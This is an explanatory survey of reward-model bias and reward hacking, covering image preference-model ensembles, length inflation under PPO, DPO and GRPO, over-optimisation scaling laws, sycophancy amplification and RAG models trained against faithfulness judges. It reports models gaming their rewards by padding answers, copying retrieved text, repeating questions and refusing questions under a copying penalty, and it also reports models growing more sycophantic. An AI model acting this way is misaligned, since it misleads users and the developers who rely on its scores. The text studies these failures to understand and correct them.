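Combining several preference models can cancel out biases they do not share. In the inpainting study, the researchers ranked the 16 candidates under each of nine scoring models and averaged the ranks. For example, if HPSv2 ranks a vivid picture first and PickScore ranks it ninth, its average rank across those two models is fifth, so it places below a picture that both rank third.

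On BrushNet, this ensemble raised GPT-4's overall score from 79.4 to 82.2, while HPSv2 alone raised it only to 79.9. PickScore alone did slightly better than the ensemble, at 82.7. On FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 and the ensemble were almost level, at 84.7 and 84.6. The ensemble's advantage is therefore that it works reasonably well on both models, so nobody has to know in advance which judge suits each model.

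The human checks support the ensemble but do not compare it with single judges. In a blind test, 30 volunteers preferred the ensemble-trained BrushNet to the original in 40% of comparisons and called 43% a tie. For FLUX.1 Fill, the figures were 45% and 40%. On a separate set of 500 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people's choices 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable guide to which picture people like, although nobody checked its scores for brightness and colour against human ones.

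Averaging cannot remove a bias that most of the models share, and Yuan and colleagues found that their ensemble still led to some reward hacking. They tried a calibrated version that scores each candidate by the average share of rivals it beats. It trains on the size of the gap between two candidates as well as on which one won. GPT-4's score for BrushNet rose from 83.1 to 83.7, and its score for FLUX.1 Fill rose from 87.6 to 88.5. But calibration also amplified the shared biases, so the researchers gave more weight to two models that had not learned from human preferences. Dropping the weakest judge from the original ensemble worked as well or better, with scores of 83.7 and 89.0.

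A reward that targets a known flaw can help more than another general measure of taste. ArtifactReward uses a vision-language model to check pictures for unrealistic flaws. Hong and colleagues refined the model's prompt automatically, using about 200 examples. ArtifactReward scored the flawless picture higher in 80% of the 202 test pairs. Adding it to HPSv2 improved realism in both sizes of Janus-Pro but somewhat lowered the rating for looks.

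For faces, Mannering and colleagues adjust the score after the preference model has produced it:

adjusted score = original score + b × attractiveness + c

They choose b and c so that the adjusted score contains as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the score's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The method needs a second model to estimate attractiveness, which introduces that model's biases. It also suits only prompts that do not mention attractiveness, since the score should depend on attractiveness when the user asks for it.

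Lim and Gandelsman propose using a language model to reject pictures that do not match the prompt, then HPSv3 to compare the looks of the rest. They did not test this, but they trained their prompt writer on Gemini's verdicts instead of HPSv3's scores. In a user study with Stable Diffusion 3.5, people preferred the resulting pictures to the ordinary ones 55.8% of the time on typical requests, counting ties as half.

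### Human taste and the user's request

One defence of preference models is that they copy what people like. The face study supports this, since people also ranked attractive faces higher, even when told to judge image quality. HPSv2's raters also chose the more colourful pictures. *HPSv3* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.94 between the model's ranking of image generators and people's. By the standard Bharadwaj and colleagues use for text, a preference that people share to the same degree is not a bias.

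This defence works best when the prompt leaves the choice open. Someone who asks for "a photo of a face" may well prefer an attractive one. But if the prompt asks for an unattractive face, a judge that rewards an attractive one is failing at half its job, which is to measure how well the picture matches the prompt.

A model that accurately reproduces its raters' preferences could still make this mistake. Annotators who judge pictures for other people's prompts have little reason to care about an odd request and may choose the prettier picture. Guo and colleagues' human check cannot show whether they do, because people judged which picture followed the prompt better, not which one they preferred. PickScore's raters wrote their own prompts, and PickScore chose pictures that followed the altered captions far more often than HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 did. Raters may therefore be better at judging how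 well a picture follows a prompt when they wrote the prompt, but the models differ in too many other ways to prove it.

HPSv3 also reflects only part of human taste. According to Guo and colleagues, its annotators had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time to qualify, and its developers trained it only on image pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This makes the training data more consistent but removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ most.

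Guo and colleagues accept that a generator can reasonably make pleasing pictures by default, but argue that it should follow an explicit request for blur or poor lighting. They also argue that most of the features they tested, such as brightness and emotion, are matters of style rather than technical faults. A generator can follow requests for unattractive features and still make attractive pictures. When captions asked for them, the HPSv3 score of Google's Nano Banana fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.1 for DanceFlux. Nano Banana still made high-quality pictures from the ordinary captions.

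## How training against a reward model lengthens answers

Language models usually write longer answers after training against a reward model, often much longer than the answers people chose in the preference data. A small bonus for length is enough to cause this, because training makes high-scoring answers exponentially more likely. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of the problem by measuring how much of the improvement in reward came from length.

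### Three datasets and a reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues started with Llama 7B models that had learned to imitate example answers. For each of three datasets, they trained a reward model on pairs of answers and then trained the language model against it with PPO. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, which covers technical questions, the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one less helpful.

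A longer answer may deserve a higher score, so the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The rest of the increase in reward came from a shift towards longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
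| Rise in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave a share of 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit and couldn't get much longer.

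Some of the longer answers were also better. One WebGPT question asks which mixture a magnet can separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a long explanation.

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

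With a target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, whatever they contain. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the starting model, with average lengths in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
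| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight drafts | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. OpenAI models picked the winners and may have been biased towards long answers. Such a bias cannot fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight drafts was longer than the answers from models trained on the formula, yet won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty pushes the model to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

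The reward models turned a mild preference for length into a strong one. People preferred the longer answer in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, and the longer answer had more upvotes in only 60% of Stack pairs. Among eight answers to the same request, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72 for WebGPT and 0.55 for Stack. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs during reward-model training and found that the models learned little from most of them. When a model scored one answer much higher than the other, the higher-scoring answer was usually the longer one, even when that choice was wrong.

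PPO does not lengthen answers under every reward. The researchers removed pairs from the Stack data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and these beat the ordinary PPO answers 57% of the time. The same balancing failed on RLCD, where the correlation between reward and length stayed at 0.62, and on WebGPT, where the reward model became barely more accurate than chance. A reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training against it did not lengthen answers, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless.

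### Longer answers without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs directly, by making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It still has an implicit reward, which is higher for answers that training has made more probable:

implicit reward = β · log(probability after training / probability before)

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues found that DPO lengthens answers too. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets in which chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. In Anthropic's dialogues, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long on average.

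The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained model's own answers. Checking the preference data would therefore not have revealed the bias, which appeared only when the model wrote answers longer than those it had learned from.

The extra length brought little benefit. When Park and colleagues added a penalty for each token, answers stayed much closer to their original length, and GPT-4, a judge with a known preference for long answers, rated them about as highly as answers trained without the penalty. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO lengthened answers less than PPO did. On WebGPT, for example, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens with DPO, compared with 230 with PPO.

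### How a small bonus becomes a large shift

The effect of a length bonus follows from the same rule for the best possible policy that Zhang and colleagues applied to typicality bias:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

A smaller β means a weaker KL penalty and more pressure to score highly. Suppose the starting policy's answers to one request have lengths L that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The reward model gives g points per token, plus points for other qualities that are independent of length. Those other points multiply the probability of every length by the same factor, so they drop out. That leaves:

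exp(−(L − μ)² / 2s²) × exp(gL / β) ∝ exp(−(L − μ − g·s²/β)² / 2s²)

The right-hand side is the original bell curve, shifted right by g·s²/β tokens. A proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* uses the general version of this result, for several correlated features.

If s is 80 tokens, g is 0.002 and β is 0.05, the average answer grows by 0.002 × 6,400 / 0.05 = 256 tokens. Doubling β to 0.1 halves the increase to 128 tokens.

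The bonus is small. An answer 100 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one scores 0.2 points higher, which gives it a 55% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. But a 256-token increase is 3.2 standard deviations, so the average answer after training would be longer than all but about 1 in 1,500 of the starting policy's answers. Variation in length affects the increase more than the bonus does, because s is squared, so a request whose answers vary half as much would gain only 64 tokens.

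Best-of-n has a gentler effect. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. If length and score have a correlation of 0.4 and a joint normal distribution, the chosen answer is longer than average by:

0.4 × 80 × 1.766 ≈ 56 tokens

Even with 1,000 drafts, the increase would be only about 104 tokens. Best-of-n can select only from answers the starting policy generates, whereas training can make very rare answers typical.

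### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that the bonus per token is the same at every length, but the DPO results of Park and colleagues contradict this. Their implicit reward hardly depended on length in the original data, so a value of g measured there would have predicted almost no growth, yet answers doubled in length. The bonus can also shrink or become a penalty if a reward model gives rambling answers lower scores.

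Length is also rarely independent of an answer's other qualities. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, a reward for accuracy will lengthen answers even when g is zero. Real lengths cannot be negative, and they often include a few very long answers, which the exponential makes much more common. The normal curve can therefore understate the growth, at least until answers reach a length limit.

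Training may also stop before it reaches the best possible policy. As a rough check, tripling the KL penalty should cut the growth in length to a third. In Singhal and colleagues' runs, the growth on WebGPT fell from 130 tokens to 20, more than predicted, while on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. Park and colleagues found longer answers at smaller values of β, as predicted. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a slight bias can have a large effect than for forecasting the length of a particular model's answers.

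### Recent reward models and training runs

Newer reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. Fein and colleagues measured rank correlations between length and score of about 0.27 to 0.37, including in models whose developers had tried to remove length bias. Some newer models in the study penalised wordy answers, but a reward model can do this and still score long answers higher overall.

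In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models against a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then repeated the training with a reward that decreased the longer an answer was relative to others in its group. The table gives benchmark scores, with average answer lengths in tokens in brackets. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult chatbot requests.

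| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

Ordinary training at least doubled the length of answers in every row. It also raised three of the four scores, so the models learned more than padding. But the adjusted reward produced equal or better scores with much less added length, which suggests that most of the extra length was unnecessary. These benchmarks rely on LLM judges, so the results do not show which answers people would prefer.

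Training can also lengthen output without a biased reward model. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, rewarding it for correct final answers. On the MATH500 problems, its output grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, its output shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens and accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%.

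### When the score rises and quality falls

Lambert describes over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after quality has peaked. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in a simulation because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to provide the "gold" score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold score.

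The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts. With 60,000 drafts, d is about 3.16 and the gold score falls to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000 drafts.

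Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the reward model cannot by themselves explain the fall in quality. If its score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then quality still rises, on average by half as much as the score. The length formula likewise predicts that answers get longer while the other qualities that the reward model rewards also improve. Quality falls only if there is another cause, such as very long answers becoming tedious or the reward model inaccurately scoring answers unlike those it was trained on.

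The simulation also cannot detect a length bias in the gold model itself. If the gold model overvalues long answers, the experiment counts the extra length as an improvement.

DPO shows a similar rise and fall. In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, GPT-4's ratings of the model peaked within the first tenth of a pass through the data, while its answers kept getting longer. A version trained with a length penalty improved throughout training. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiment as its closest precedent, but notes that the experiment gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference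 data.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

The same exponential weighting applies to features that an answer either has or lacks. Shapira and colleagues used it to work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward / β) among those answers, and m₀ the average among answers that correct the user. Then:

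share that agree after training = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Sycophancy rises only if m₁ is greater than m₀. When training pressure is weak, this requires agreeing answers to have a higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers agree with a user's false belief, and the rest correct it and score 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. Weak training pressure (β = 10) reduces agreement to 19%, but strong pressure (β = 0.5) raises it to 58%, because the exponential weighting heavily favors the few answers that score 3. If a policy almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with, training has little agreement to amplify.

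Shapira and colleagues also connect the reward to annotators' choices. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections when the average log-odds of annotators preferring agreement are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still fail this condition. For example, if it wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs but only 1% in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when annotators judge answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistaken belief, but the researchers did not test this.

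One study tested whether reward models favour agreement. For each question in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The overall effect of training therefore depends on the mix of prompts. The model examined in the study was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

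Their proposed remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep sycophancy at its starting level. The required penalty is β · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the strong-pressure example, it is 0.86 points. They did not train a model with this penalty, and using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement.

Training does not always amplify a reward model's biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B against the same Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used. Without a length penalty, the Llama model's stated confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, stayed at their starting levels, perhaps because any preference for high stated confidence rarely applied, as in Leng and colleagues' ordinary training. Confidence rose and accuracy fell only when the researchers penalised length.

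## Question-answering models trained on what reference-free judges score

Language models trained to give answers that agree with a source text can learn to copy the source without answering the question. The problem arises in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which many search engines and assistants use. In RAG, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them.

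Suppose someone asks whether chewing gum after surgery shortens hospital stays, and the search finds this invented trial report: "The trial enrolled 120 patients after bowel surgery. Half of them chewed gum three times a day. They went home after 5.1 days on average, and the others after 5.2 days." A good short answer would be "No, gum barely shortened the stay."

### How a faithfulness judge checks an answer

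*Ragas* (2023) introduced RAGAS, a widely used reference-free judge that gives RAG systems three scores. Faithfulness measures whether the answer's claims follow from the retrieved text, answer relevance measures whether the answer addresses the question, and context relevance measures whether the retrieved text contains only what the question needs.

*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) sets out the prompts for faithfulness. A language model first breaks each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. It then decides whether the retrieved text supports each statement, yes or no. The score is:

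faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Neither step uses the correct answer, and a mistake in the search doesn't lower the score. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a system for screening possible breaches of environmental law, notes that a report can count as faithful even if it cites a condition the search retrieved by mistake.

Other judges define faithfulness differently. DeepEval looks for claims that contradict the retrieved text, so an answer written with no retrieved text has nothing to contradict. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), such answers scored 0.978, higher than answers based on retrieved text (0.893 to 0.902). RAGAS instead requires the retrieved text to support the answer's claims. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that RAGAS counts even "I don't have that information" as an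 unsupported claim, so a model can lose points for admitting a gap in its documents.

### Word overlap as the training reward

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained RAG models with GRPO and a related algorithm, GDPO. The reward was a set of word-overlap measures that stood in for the judges' criteria. A judge like RAGAS needs several language model calls for every answer, while counting shared words takes almost no compute.

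A simple measure of this kind is the share of an answer's meaningful words that also appear in the retrieved text. *A Tool for Anonymized Clinical Knowledge Retrieval and Speaker Interaction Analysis* (2026) uses a similar count to estimate the risk that an answer contains invented claims. The table shows how three answers about chewing gum score on this measure and on the faithfulness formula, assuming that the judge accepts "barely shortened" as a fair reading of the two averages.

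| Answer | Supported claims | Faithfulness | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, gum barely shortened the stay." | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 25% |
| "No, gum barely shortened the stay, and the gap could be chance." | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 17% |
| "The trial enrolled 120 patients after bowel surgery. Half of them chewed gum three times a day." | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 100% |

The third answer gets full marks on both measures but leaves out whether gum helped. The second answer loses half its faithfulness score for a sensible caution, because the trial report includes no statistical test.

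The first answer is a good paraphrase, which word overlap gives a low score and RAGAS gives full marks. Copying is the surest way to score well on word overlap, whereas training directly on RAGAS would encourage copying less. Nagori's experiment therefore shows what happens when developers train on the stand-ins and then rely on the judges. It does not show that training on RAGAS itself would have led the models to copy.

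The copying appeared in three model families, on a general-knowledge benchmark, and under every tested reward weighting that gave credit for overlap with the retrieved text. The copying rate was also 100% on papers published after each model's training data ended, so the models were copying the retrieved text rather than reciting it from memory.

### Answers without a score

RAGAS returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base models' answers to the same questions. An average that skips the missing scores can therefore cover as little as 59% of a copying model's answers.

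An answer can have no score if the judge finds no claims in it, which makes the score zero divided by zero, or if the software cannot read the judge's verdict. Copied headings or strings of figures in the answer might cause either failure.

Let c be the share of answers with a score, s their average score, and u the average that the other answers would have received. Then:

average over all answers = c·s + (1 − c)·u

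Suppose RAGAS scores 95% of a base model's answers, averaging 0.80, and 65% of a copying model's answers, averaging 0.95. The unscored answers' average must lie between 0 and 1, so the average over all answers is between 0.76 and 0.81 for the base model and between 0.62 and 0.97 for the copying model. The copying model appears to lead by 0.15, but either model could be more faithful.

The reported average is too low if the unscored answers are exact copies of the source, which are highly faithful, and probably too high if they are meaningless fragments. Comparing only the questions on which both models received a score ensures that both are judged on the same questions, but it still leaves out the copying model's unscored answers. Reporting the share of answers scored alongside the average is safer. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, treats an unreadable verdict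 as an error.

### A format penalty that increased copying

Developers often respond to gaming by penalising its visible symptoms, such as badly formatted output. Nagori tested four versions of a training pipeline: one with a format penalty, one with a cleaning step, one with both and one with neither. Nagori used the same six random seeds for each version, so that differences in starting conditions would not favour any of them.

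The penalty raised the copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 with cleaning alone. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a penalty on answer length likewise led to a different fault, as the model's stated confidence rose and its accuracy fell.

One reason may be that the penalty saturated, so once an answer reached the maximum penalty, further faults did not lower its reward. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average. Suppose two answers have overlap scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and both receive the maximum penalty of 1. Their rewards fall to −0.1 and −0.6, but the first is still 0.25 above the average and the second 0.25 below it, as before. The penalty therefore does not affect which answer training reinforces.

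That would explain a penalty that had no effect, but not one that increased copying. Passages from published papers may also have had cleaner formatting than the models' own text, in which case copying them would have avoided the penalty and raised the overlap score.

### Accuracy on medical questions

To check whether copying harmed the answers, Nagori used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers of yes, no or maybe. Models trained with the pipeline's own training program averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the base model. A faithfulness judge would still have given their copied text a high score.

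Nagori counted only answers that a model stated itself, because a copied passage may happen to contain the right answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a looser rule counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. A component trained with that rule learned to choose long answers that listed several names. Under a strict rule, the system's score on one test fell from 48.9 to 19.2. So a judge that has the correct answer can still be gamed if its matching rule is loose.

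An accuracy of 0.21 is below the 0.33 expected from guessing randomly between yes, no and maybe, so many of the trained models' outputs probably gave no answer of their own rather than a wrong one.

Across twelve retrained models, copying and accuracy had a correlation of −0.74, though with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to −0.3. The correlation also doesn't prove that copying caused the loss of accuracy, since a training setting that increases copying could reduce accuracy in other ways. The position of the copied text is better evidence. Accuracy fell when copied text replaced the answer, but not when the model answered first and then added unnecessary copied text.

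Repeating the question inside tags was another way to game the judges, and it did not reduce accuracy. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains that RAGAS measures answer relevance by having a language model guess the question from the answer, then comparing the guess with the real question. If an answer begins "Does chewing gum after surgery shorten hospital stays?", the guess is easy. A measure of word overlap with the question would also reward the repetition. The repetition adds clutter, but the model can still write "No" after it, so the answer is not lost.

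Rewarding correct answers would address the loss of accuracy, but it requires known answers and does not guarantee faithfulness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested search models whose training rewarded only the final result. The best model scored only 0.586 for how faithfully its reasoning followed the retrieved text on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence.

### Training on a real faithfulness checker

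A reward that checks meaning can also teach a model to copy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model, Bespoke-MiniCheck, to estimate the probability that the retrieved passages support each sentence of an answer. The reward was the share of sentences with a probability of at least 50%.

This reward favours copying even if the checker makes no mistakes, because models make more errors in their own sentences than in copied ones. In a set of answers labelled by people, 12.2% of the sentences the models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and a and c are the support rates for a model's own sentences and for copied ones, then:

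reward = a + ρ · (c − a)

With the human figures, a is 0.878 and c is 0.981. Raising the copied share from 40% to 80% then raises the reward from 0.919 to 0.960, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. In the table, copied words are those in runs of five or more words that exactly match the passages. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how many of the known short answers appear in the text.

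| Training | Reward | Copied words | Answer length (words) | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

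All four methods raised the reward and lowered exact match. Ordinary GRPO earned a nearly perfect reward with answers averaging 14 words, most of them copied. Penalising copying led the model to refuse most questions. RAGAS might have discouraged those refusals, since it can count an admission of ignorance as unsupported. How a model games the reward therefore depends partly on the judge.

These results support Nagori's finding with a different reward and different questions, and show that the problem extends beyond crude word counts. But how much copying readers will accept depends on the task. A lawyer may want the exact wording of a clause, and Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary faithfulness reward suits such uses. They also cite a study of AI search engines in which answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to people.

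### Credit for sentences the model writes

GRPO adds to the problem because it reinforces or discourages each answer as a whole. Among the sentences that GRPO would have either reinforced or discouraged, Pham and colleagues found that it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones, 75.5% of the supported ones the model wrote itself, and 58.8% of the empty ones. Copied sentences therefore benefit from appearing in a high-scoring answer almost as often as supported original ones do.

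Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if at least half its words are copied, if the question alone is enough to support it, or if the passages do not support it. For any other sentence, the credit depends on p, the checker's estimated probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − log(p) / log(0.5)

A probability of 0.6 earns 0.26 and a probability of 0.9 earns 0.85, so the model gains more from claims to which the checker assigns a high probability. Training then compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question. Copied, empty and unsupported sentences always rank last.

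The researchers tested four models on five datasets. In the median case, the share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. People checking answers from Llama 3.1 8B found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before this training and 24.8% after. They preferred the new answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the old ones in 12, and the rest were ties. That difference is too small to establish a preference.

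The copying test looks for exact wording, so it misses close paraphrases, although the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than before training in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The reward also gives no credit for declining to answer. The trained models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer, and in those cases an LLM judge preferred the untrained model's refusal.

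## How well automated judges agree with people, and how their scores are corrected

On general chatbot questions, current LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The commonly cited figure of about 85% agreement is less informative than it seems, because it depends on how researchers treat ties and agreement by chance. Researchers can use human labels on a sample of outputs to correct a judge's average score, but once developers train a model to score higher with that judge, the old labels may give the wrong correction.

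### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose an automated judge and a person compare the same 100 pairs of answers. The person can declare a tie, but the judge always picks a winner.

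| | Person prefers A | Person prefers B | Person declares a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 32 | 6 | 12 | 50 |
| Judge prefers B | 6 | 32 | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 38 | 38 | 24 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 64 of the 100 pairs. The judge picks A half the time and the person picks A 38% of the time, so by chance they would both pick A in 0.5 × 0.38 = 19% of pairs. They would also both pick B in 19% of pairs, so chance agreement is 38%. Kappa is (0.64 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.42. Without the 24 ties, they agree on 64 of 76 pairs, or 84%, and kappa is 0.68.

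Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school pupils. The judges recognised good feedback more than 96% of the time but caught bad feedback less than 25% of the time. If 90% of the feedback were good, a judge with those rates would agree with people 89% of the time, but its kappa would be only about 0.25. Lagonsin reports that Google's guidance recommends chance-corrected measures because a lenient judge can look accurate when most outputs are good.

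### 21 judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues, whose audit found almost no correlation between length and verdict, also measured agreement. They collected about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 harder items, labelled for correctness instead of preference. The table shows five of the 21 judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
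|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Agreement on MT-Bench was near 85%, but kappa was only near 0.48. Chance agreement cannot account for most of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If all three verdicts (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be 33%, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

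Ties are a more likely explanation. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. In Soumik's MT-Bench sample, people declared a tie 24% of the time. The invented table above uses that share and gives similar results, with 84% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Much of the low kappa may therefore come from judges picking a winner where people saw none, which is a smaller fault than picking the worse answer.

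The judges' rankings changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. These MT-Bench ranks mean little, since the 13 judges from 5th to 17th place are within 0.035 of each other. But Llama's agreement with the labels also dropped, from 84% to 66% (guessing between two answers would give 50%). A judge can agree with people about chatbot answers and still be poor at telling which of two solutions to a hard problem is correct. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least one benchmark of each kind. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 placed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

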